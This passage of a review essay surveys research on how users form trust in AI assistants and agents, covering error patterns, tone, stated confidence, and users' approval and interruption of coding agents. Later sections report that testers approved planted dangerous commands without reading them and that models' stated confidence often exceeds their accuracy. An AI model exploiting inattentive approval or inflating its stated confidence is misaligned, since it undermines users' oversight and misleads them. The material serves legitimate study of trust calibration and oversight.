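The study compared ChatGPT's mistakes with human difficulty on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. It measured human difficulty by the share of online participants who got each problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82 percent of the problems right. It failed about one in five whether people found them easy or hard, so human difficulty did not predict its mistakes.

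In the prediction experiment, 911 people judged ChatGPT and 222 judged a randomly chosen human test-taker. Participants tried ten problems themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had got each one right. For every ten-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, the estimates fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for the human. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, giving it about a 90 percent chance on the easiest and 65 percent on the hardest.

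The gentler slope for ChatGPT may reflect partial projection, or people may have applied human difficulty to ChatGPT and humans in the same way but thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Consistent with the second explanation, the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans had a slope of 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux then measured how one result changed people's beliefs, with 809 participants judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a human. Participants estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw whether the one they were judging had solved a different problem that was either very easy or very hard, and estimated again.

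As predicted, when a problem was harder, a failure lowered belief in ChatGPT less and a success raised it more. For a problem 70 points harder than another, belief fell about 5 points less after a failure and rose about 11 points more after a success. For human test-takers, the differences were about 11 and 14 points.

Difficulty mattered less after failures than after successes, especially for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that similarity might explain this. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so success on a hard problem showed high ability on a similar task, while failure on an easy one showed low ability on a less similar task. If they are right, people use both difficulty and similarity to make predictions, and a trust model needs to include both.

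### All or nothing

A user who judges a system by a single ability value has trouble with an AI that does well on tasks people find hard but only moderately on tasks they find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who judges difficulty entirely by how hard people find a task will never settle on using AI for one kind of task and people for the other. If the AI beats people at the hard tasks, the user infers that it is more able overall and must also beat them at the easy ones. The user eventually gives the AI all of the tasks or none of them.

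An experiment tested this by showing participants 30 problems that people found easy and 30 that people found hard, in random order and marked by colour. For each problem, participants chose either an AI system or a random person to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

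The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which produces an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving it every problem. Dreyfuss and Raux call giving it every problem over-adoption, and they expected this to be more common when the AI seemed human. For 59 participants, they named the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo and displayed its sample answers as if someone were typing. For the other 58, they called it a "black box" and avoided any human reference.

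Thirty-four percent of participants gave everything to Morgan, compared with 15 percent for the black box. More participants made the best choice with the black box (73 percent) than with Morgan (55 percent). Describing the AI as a black box also lowered people's expectations of it, which alone could have made them use it less, but the difference in over-adoption remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations.

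In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants also over-adopted less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many of them had misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later sample.

Most participants in the later sample divided the work correctly even with Morgan, which they would not have done if they had projected completely. Many people can evidently keep separate expectations for different kinds of task when the kinds are clearly marked and they get feedback after every decision, but users of an assistant rarely have either.

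### Equally useless answers

The kind of error can affect trust even when the harm to the user is the same. Dreyfuss and Raux showed this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stored one and displays its staff-checked answer. When it fails, it displays a good answer to a different question.

If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it is useless to explain where in the car to install the seat or to recommend a brand of baby food, but a person might plausibly have misheard the question in the first way. Dreyfuss and Raux asked parents to rate real chatbot answers for usefulness and, separately, for how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question as the chatbot had. They then selected five pairs of answers to the same question that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding was.

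In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read five real conversations. The first three contained useful answers, and the last two contained either the more reasonable errors or the stranger ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey answered correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The stranger errors lowered trust by about 75 percent more than the reasonable ones did, and estimated accuracy by about 80 percent more.

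The type of error participants saw also affected their behaviour. When they could choose a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second asked the chatbot a question. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on later use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

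A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be a bad adviser on other matters too. Dewey made the same mistake only because its method of comparing texts picked the wrong entry, and most of its answers were very useful. Even so, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. A user who knows little about a system needs some initial assumption, and learning about each task separately would take longer.

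### Weights that depend on the task and the error

The Beta model can accommodate these findings if its weights vary. Let d be how difficult a task seems to the user, from 0 for something anyone could do to 1 for something almost no one could. Let m be how strongly the user judges the system by that difficulty, also from 0 to 1. Finally, let k be 1 for an ordinary error and larger for a strange one. A simple version is

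weight of a success = w_s·(1 + m·(2d − 1))

weight of a failure = w_f·k·(1 + m·(1 − 2d))

If m is 0 and k is 1, these are the fixed weights of the original model. As m increases, successes on hard tasks and failures on easy tasks get more weight, while successes on easy tasks and failures on hard tasks get less.

The user from the earlier examples, with α = 6, β = 4 and basic weights of 1 and 3, asks an assistant for help with spreadsheets. Here, m is 1. Adding up a short column has a difficulty of 0.1, and finding a mistake in a large financial model has a difficulty of 0.9. With fixed weights, trust would go from 0.60 to 0.64 after any success and to 0.46 after any failure.

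The strange error might be that the user asks for the total of the column and gets a history of accounting. If k is 2.3, a strange error on a task of medium difficulty lowers this user's trust by about 75 percent more than an ordinary error does, as in the parenting experiment. The last column of the table shows trust in a different task, with a similarity of 0.3 to spreadsheet work.

| Outcome | Weight | Trust in spreadsheet work | Trust in the other task |
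|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the hard task | 1.8 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Success on the easy task | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Failure on the hard task | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Failure on the easy task | 5.4 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strange failure on the easy task | 12.4 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

An ordinary failure at adding up a column now lowers trust in the unrelated task more than a failure on the financial model lowers trust in spreadsheet work. Choosing k requires care, because an error may seem strange simply because the task was easy, and the model would then count the task's easiness twice.

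Varying weights also change where trust settles. Suppose a user gives two systems equal numbers of the easy and hard tasks, and each system is right 80 percent of the time. One makes all its mistakes on the hard tasks and the other on the easy ones. With fixed weights, trust in both would approach 0.57. With the new weights, it would approach 0.84 for the system that fails at hard tasks and 0.47 for the one that fails at easy tasks.

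Developers could therefore gain trust by changing which mistakes a system makes, without reducing their number. In an interview with Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested a similar approach, in which models are trained to maximise a success rate weighted by what people infer from each answer. Its effect on calibration would depend on whether users had been trusting the system too little or too much.

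Besides new weights, the model must have starting values of α and β that depend on difficulty, because Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected less of ChatGPT on hard problems before they had seen any results. The modeller also needs an estimate of d for every task. A language model trained on people's judgments, as BERT was, might estimate d from the text of a request, although BERT learned only to predict whether beliefs would change.

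### Whether newer models fail where people expect

Projection misleads users only if a system's mistakes don't match what people find difficult. GPT-3.5's mistakes on the school problems didn't, but results from newer models are mixed.

Some models do tend to fail on the same problems as people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on 160 problems that involved inferring an explanation. People were right 85 percent of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 49 percent of the time on problems that at least three quarters got wrong. Human and model accuracy across problems correlated at 0.67.

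How closely a model's accuracy follows human accuracy can depend on the type of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately obscured code. The accuracy of reasoning models correlated with human accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47, but the correlation was close to zero for models tuned for coding or for following instructions. Users can't usually tell from the interface which type of model is answering.

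A well-known measure of AI progress on software tasks assumes something very like the ability model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long human experts take to complete each task. It then fits a logistic curve for each AI model that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of that time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent serves as the model's ability. But the time a human needs doesn't reflect some of what makes a task hard for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

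Models also make mistakes that few people would expect. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time, although over 80 percent of people found them. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gave models abstract puzzles that people had solved as pictures. OpenAI's o3 beat people when it received the puzzles as text, but the models did considerably worse with images. A user who had seen o3 solve the text versions would have had little reason to expect the weaker performance with images.

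*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reason better, they solve more of the problems that people find hard, and human difficulty becomes a less reliable guide to the remaining failures. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call leading models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. A user who learns a list of specific failures may find that the next release has fixed them.

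Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains how unevenness could persist as models improve. He compares a model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge, which is least safe where the gaps between supports are longest. If gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average gap is 5 metres, but 80 percent of the bridge's length is over the long gaps, so the gap beneath someone crossing averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but 80 percent of the length is still over the long ones.

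In Gans's theory, a more capable model makes smaller errors on average, but its errors remain just as unevenly spread. This follows from his assumption that the extra knowledge is scattered in the same way as before, and developers could do better by targeting the largest gaps. He also shows that users are slow to learn which tasks a model does reliably if tasks vary along many dimensions or if reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

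### Whether users still judge AI by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux collected their data in 2023 and 2024, when many people had little experience with these systems. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested the same idea more recently in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) and got a different result.

In one study, 577 adults in the United States saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. They did not see the new results until the end, so their bids reflected what they learned from the first ten attempts.

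Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a difference, but this one was not significant (p = 0.16). They had designed the experiment to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as that of two extra errors, which changed bids by only two or three cents.

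Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell significantly more after errors on simple diagrams. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, since failures on easy tasks may make people think less of AI without changing what they will pay to use it. A model of trust would then need m above zero, but a model fitted to the bids might not need m.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may care more about being able to predict where a system will fail than about whether it fails like a human. Calculators don't resemble people, but people know what calculators can do and readily rely on them. In this experiment, the errors followed a simple pattern that participants could learn. If an assistant handled one contract well and misread a similar one, its errors would be much harder to learn, and Anthis and colleagues expect such unpredictability to reduce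 reliance more.

Experience with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. They may have learned that AI can fail at easy things, which would mean that m falls as people become more familiar with AI. But Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and they compared different people at one time. Researchers would need to repeat one of the earlier experiments with the same kinds of task and measures to establish that users' inferences have changed since 2023.

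## Trust that follows the wording of an answer

In the Beta model, trust changes only after a result. This suits a warning light, which gives the same signal every time. A language model's answer also contains arguments, explanations and expressions of confidence or doubt, so it can affect trust before the user knows any result. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, for example, conversations persuaded more students than one-line hints did. To test directly whether trust changes only after a result, researchers have to vary the wording of answers while keeping their correctness the same.

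### Tone

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, written more conversationally for some participants than for others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to think of a conversational assistant as a machine that cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Some participants could click a button to check the information, and trust fell only among those who clicked, while a small warning icon was not enough to lower it.

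Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so it can't show how tone affects trust in right answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested both right and wrong answers. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. For half the participants, a language model had rewritten the chatbot's answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!".

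The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when it was worded warmly (p = 0.030). The odds were 1.9 times as high for right answers (p = 0.057) and 1.6 times as high for all answers together (p = 0.077). The estimates for right and wrong answers are nearly the same, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers. Warmth may increase agreement whether or not the answer is right, but even the evidence for that is weak. The analysis may also have underestimated the effect, because it controlled for general trust in chatbots, which participants reported after the task. If warmth raised that trust, the analysis would have excluded any resulting increase in agreement.

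### Length and expressed confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both the length of answers and the confidence they expressed. In the second experiment, 179 people each saw one of three older language models' answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", then gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results.

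For all three models, people's estimates rose with each increase in expressed confidence. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them recognise errors. The chance that someone rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.50.

Longer explanations differ in content as well as style, because they give more reasons. Telling the model to express doubt also changed the reasons it gave. In one physics example, two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. The long, unsure version added the mistaken objection that the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader who trusted this version less may have been responding to that objection as well as to the words "not completely sure".

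Other features of an answer also affect how much people rely on it. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that citations can raise trust even when they provide little support. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing how uncertain the model was about individual words or word fragments increased people's overall agreement with it.

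### Trust in one answer or in the system

These results could mean that confident wording makes a user trust the current answer more without changing what they expect from the next one, or that it raises their lasting trust in the system.

The Beta model can represent both with two additions. Let c describe the wording, from −1 for open doubt through 0 for moderate confidence to 1 for full confidence. Trust in the current answer then follows from

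trust / (1 − trust) = (α / β)·g^c

where g measures how strongly the user responds to wording. If g is 1, wording has no immediate effect. For lasting effects, each answer also adds v·c to α if c is positive, or v·|c| to β if it is negative. These additions come on top of the usual weight for a success or failure. The same terms could represent tone or length, with their own values of g and v.

Suppose the user from the earlier examples (α = 6, β = 4) has g = 2. Their trust is 0.75 in a confident answer, 0.60 in a moderate one and 0.43 in a doubtful one. If v is 0, confident answers don't change the user's trust in a later moderate one. If v is 0.5, ten confident answers raise α to 11 and trust in the next moderate answer to 0.73, even if the user never learns whether any of the ten were right.

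An experiment therefore has to give people different wording at first and the same wording later to tell the two readings apart. Steyvers and colleagues asked only about individual answers and showed each person a mix of styles. Liao and Sundar had participants rate the assistant after a single answer, and Yazan and colleagues kept the same tone throughout. None of these experiments can separate g from v.

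*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* shows that words can change trust in language models in general. Without seeing any results, participants who read about the risks of using these models for health information trusted them less than those who did not. However, the warnings were about the models and were not part of an answer.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, came closer to separating the two. They had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw the question and an opening phrase such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, which won or lost them points, or say they would look up the answer later. Both agents used 20 moderate phrases, to which one added 10 confident phrases and the other 10 doubtful ones.

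Players relied on moderate phrases from the confident agent 52 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the doubtful agent, the opposite of what we would expect if confident wording built lasting trust. Yet they rated the confident agent as more competent (3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45), and 74 percent were willing to play another round with it, compared with 40 percent for the doubtful agent.

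People may judge a phrase against the way an agent usually talks. In the model, c would then be the phrase's score minus the agent's average. If a moderate phrase scores 0, the averages are 0.33 for the confident agent and −0.33 for the doubtful one. The user above would then trust a moderate phrase at 0.54 when the confident agent says it and 0.65 when the doubtful one does. A lasting gain in trust for the confident agent would narrow this gap, so the result does not rule out such a gain.

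Willingness to play again is weaker evidence of lasting trust, because an agent that often expresses doubt gives players fewer chances to score. The five-point difference in reliance is also less certain than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In their significance test, they treat 1,000 random resamples of the data for each agent as separate observations, which can make even a tiny difference look significant. In another experiment, they found that greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

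### When confidence and results disagree

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people long enough to observe lasting effects. Participants saw 60 made-up questions with answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then saw the result. In the control group, confidence was higher for right answers throughout. Two other groups saw ten answers like these, then five misleading ones, then 45 more like the first ten. The misleading answers were wrong with 70 to 100 percent confidence in one group and right with 10 to 40 percent confidence in the other.

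Bets averaged about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw confident errors, and that group's bets stayed lower long after the errors had stopped. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind.

Confident errors lowered bets, but it is unclear how much the confidence contributed, because no group saw five errors with low confidence. Right answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, though by less. This is better evidence that confidence affects trust, because five successes in a row can only raise trust in the Beta model.

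Participants bet on their own judgment, so they could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. The bets therefore measured how useful people found the stated confidence, more than how often they expected the AI to be right. A model could represent this by moving g towards 1 whenever the stated confidence doesn't match the result. A user who has seen enough wrong answers given with high confidence and right answers given with low confidence would then ignore the system's stated confidence.

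Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried to predict participants' choices. In predicting whether a participant would accept an answer, a constant prediction was right 69 percent of the time, and a model that used only the stated confidence was right 82 percent of the time. Adding the participant's history raised this by just one point. History helped much more in predicting the size of the bet. The average error was 3.2 cents for a constant prediction, 2.9 cents using confidence alone and 2.0 cents using both confidence and history. A trust model that omits either wording or experience would therefore miss part of how people responded.

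### What happens if a model leaves out wording

Leaving out an answer's wording can also make a trust model's other numbers misleading. Suppose an assistant expresses confidence in all its right answers and doubt in all its wrong ones, and the user never learns which answers are right. A researcher who does know records the user's trust in each answer and fits the ordinary Beta model.

With g = 2, trust in the first answer is 0.75 if it is right and 0.43 if it is wrong. The fitted model reproduces these numbers from a starting value of 0.60 only with a weight of 6 for a success and 4 for a failure. The user is responding only to the wording, but the researcher would conclude that the user can recognise errors. If the developers then made the assistant sound confident every time, the fitted model would still predict trust of 0.43 in a wrong answer, while the user's trust would be 0.75.

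The problem remains when wording and correctness only partly match. If 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones are confident, and the rest express doubt, average trust is 0.69 in right answers and 0.56 in wrong ones. Outcome feedback does not remove the problem either. If the true weights are 1 and 3, the lasting effect is v = 0.5, and wording matches correctness perfectly, the fitted weights would be 1.5 and 3.5. To estimate the effects of wording and correctness separately, researchers need data that include wrong answers worded confidently and right answers that express doubt.

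### How well expressed confidence tracks correctness

Users may have good reason to respond to wording, since expressed doubt can be a sign of error. Such doubt could even partly replace missing feedback on whether answers were right. If a user accepts confident answers and rejects doubtful ones, then h (the share of right answers that the user judges right) is the share of right answers that sound confident, and f (the share of wrong answers that the user judges right) is the share of wrong answers that sound confident.

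Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured how well four language models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With only two levels of confidence, h − f would be twice the score minus 1. The table also shows results from Steyvers and colleagues, who used different questions and models, so comparisons between the two studies are rough.

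| Measure of confidence | Score | h − f with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states as a number (Kumaran) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Model's internal probabilities (Kumaran) | 0.62–0.80 | 0.24–0.60 |
| People's estimates after reading ordinary explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.18–0.20 |
| Model's internal probabilities (Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.75–0.78 | 0.49–0.56 |

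Stated confidence therefore ranged from nearly useless to somewhat informative. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were more informative. Kumaran also showed each model its earlier answer and had it either give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

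Other tests are less favourable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence failed a validity test in all seven frontier models examined.

Most users see phrases such as "probably" instead of numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that such phrases matched accuracy on multiple-choice questions better than stated numbers did, though less well than internal probabilities. But people interpret the phrases differently. Native speakers of seven languages gave the range of confidence that each phrase suggested, and the average range in English was 23 percentage points wide. Japanese speakers gave lower values to highly confident phrases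 than speakers of the other languages did. The value of c therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

Developers can make wording more informative. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose expressed confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations, but they did not answer the questions more accurately themselves. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, almost all its errors came with stated confidence above 50 percent. Afterwards, most came with 50 percent or less. A user who had learned to ignore the old version's stated confidence would need to start paying attention to the new version's.

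## What users do with their trust: accepting, checking and interrupting

A trust model needs a further rule to predict users' behaviour as well as their trust. Modellers wrote the older rules for people who could either let a machine act or take over from it. Users of assistants and agents have more options, and their choices affect what they later learn about the system.

### From two options to many

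In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task, taking over from the robot always scored 0. With the wine glass, a robot success scored 3 points and a failure lost 9, so leaving the glass to the robot had a positive expected score only if the robot's chance of success was above 75 percent. For the can of fish, the threshold was 67 percent. Dropping a bottle lost no points, so even someone who distrusted the robot had no reason to take over. In the model Chen and colleagues fitted to participants' choices, people took over most often for the glass and least often for the bottles, and less often as their trust rose.

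A robot can therefore treat a takeover as evidence of low trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also presents low trust, which the robot cannot observe directly, as a possible reason for a takeover.

Someone using a chatbot can accept an answer, edit it, check it against another source or ask again. With an agent, they can also approve its actions one at a time, or let it run and interrupt if something goes wrong. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing their agents while configuring them and planning the work, before there was a result to accept or reject.

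These behaviours do not all fall as trust rises. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 mostly frequent chatbot users and found almost no correlation between their general trust in a chatbot's answers and how often they double-checked before acting on them (0.01, 95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Users with more trust were slightly more likely to ask for improvements, to correct the chatbot and to want to approve its automatic actions. Those correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.23 but were not significant when Pyae compared ranks instead of raw scores. In the older models, wanting to approve every action would suggest distrust.

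The survey doesn't rule out a weak link between trust and checking. Pyae measured each with a single question, and removing five people who had given the same rating throughout changed the correlation to −0.12, which was still not significant. A question about general trust also can't show whether people check the answers they trust least. Respondents did distinguish between kinds of answer, since 68 percent said they always checked factual content but only 37 percent said they always checked creative ideas.

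A simple rule explains how trust could matter for each answer and still correlate poorly with checking across people. If a check would find any error, it is worth making when

(1 − trust) × (cost of an undetected error) > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes ten minutes. A user with trust of 0.9 in a figure for a tax return, where an error would waste ten hours, faces an expected loss of one hour and should check. A user with trust of 0.6 in a film recommendation, where a bad choice would waste 20 minutes, faces an expected loss of eight minutes and should not. The more trusting user has more reason to check because an error would waste more time. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents described a similar rule and said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical.

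### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

The clearest evidence against a two-option rule comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. In the period covered by Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval. They could also interrupt it during a turn, the stretch of work from when it starts to when it stops.

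Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions.

Auto-approval and interruption rates both rise as users gain experience. A model in which more trust always means less intervention can't fit both trends, because it predicts that rising trust leads to more auto-approval and fewer interruptions, and that falling trust does the opposite.

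Anthropic's main explanation is that users move from approving actions to monitoring them. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt, but someone who has switched approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. A trust model could represent this by letting trust determine how the user supervises the agent, and the type of supervision determine how often they interrupt. Within each type, more trust could still mean fewer interruptions.

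The shift from 20 to 40 percent of sessions using auto-approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, only if users interrupted 21 percent of turns with auto-approval and 1 percent without it. This calculation assumes that experience changes neither rate and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If the real difference between the two rates is smaller, something else must account for part of the rise.

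Experienced users may take on harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic also raises. Interruptions were more common on complex tasks, so a user could trust the agent more on every task and still interrupt more often overall. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the estimated value of the average Claude Code task, based on freelance prices, rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. This is only indirect support, because the figure describes all users over time and not how each user's tasks change with experience.

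The loss of less satisfied users could produce both trends even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose half of new users auto-approve 40 percent of their sessions and interrupt 9 percent of turns, while the other half never auto-approve and interrupt 1 percent. The averages are 20 and 5 percent. If everyone in the second group stops using the product, the averages rise to 40 and 9 percent. Beginners do seem to give up more easily. When sessions ran into trouble, people who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19 percent of them, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may keep using the product, and only data that follow the same users over time could show how much these losses matter.

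Interruptions are also an unreliable sign of distrust. Anthropic had Claude, its language model, classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, users had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step, such as testing the program, themselves. A trust model that counted every interruption as a failure would predict lower trust after some sessions that had gone well.

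The trend among Anthropic's staff matched the older trust models. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater trust could explain the fall, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even if trust stays the same.

In logs collected outside the company, users expressed most of their disagreement without interrupting the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. These developers interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5 percent of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the eight months of data. They objected far more often after the agent had finished. In response to about 46 percent of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported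 a failure. Interruptions therefore made up only about one in eleven objections.

The share of agent-written code that developers keep is just as hard to interpret. Developers committed 65 percent of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, and 56 percent in sessions where they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean that the agent's work suited developers better or that they examined it less.

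### Approval without attention

Rates of auto-approval became harder to interpret in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would run in auto mode from 14 August unless the user had chosen another setting. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Users may keep the default without having decided to trust the agent, and those who welcome auto mode may trust the automated check more than the agent. Researchers who compare rates from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new default for a rise in trust.

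Manual approval is also a poor measure of trust. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate was reasonable. But a trust model that equates approval with trust would imply that the same people trusted the agent's actions almost completely and its plans much less.

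An experiment by Anthropic suggests that people often approve actions without considering them. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have stopped reading the requests, but in a two-option model the fall in refusals would count as growing trust.

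The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support the switch to auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But developers also report that they often approve actions with little attention. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

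Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61 percent compared with 67 percent). Reviewing code and reviewing actions protect against different problems, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. A trust model therefore can't predict how carefully someone reviews actions from how carefully they review results.

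Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. A difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. This is consistent with trust reducing checking, but the survey did not measure trust, and time pressure could produce the same pattern.

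Supervision also takes effort, which may be why people skip it. Of the developers, 63 percent found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Under the checking rule above, the more effort a check takes, the less trust a user needs to skip it. Two people with the same trust and task could then behave differently because one is tired.

The independence that developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities. Differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2 percent. The remaining 70 percent includes measurement error and individual preferences, such as one developer giving an agent freedom in testing and another in documentation. So the small figure for activities does not mean that each developer treats all tasks alike.

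### Does taking part improve trust?

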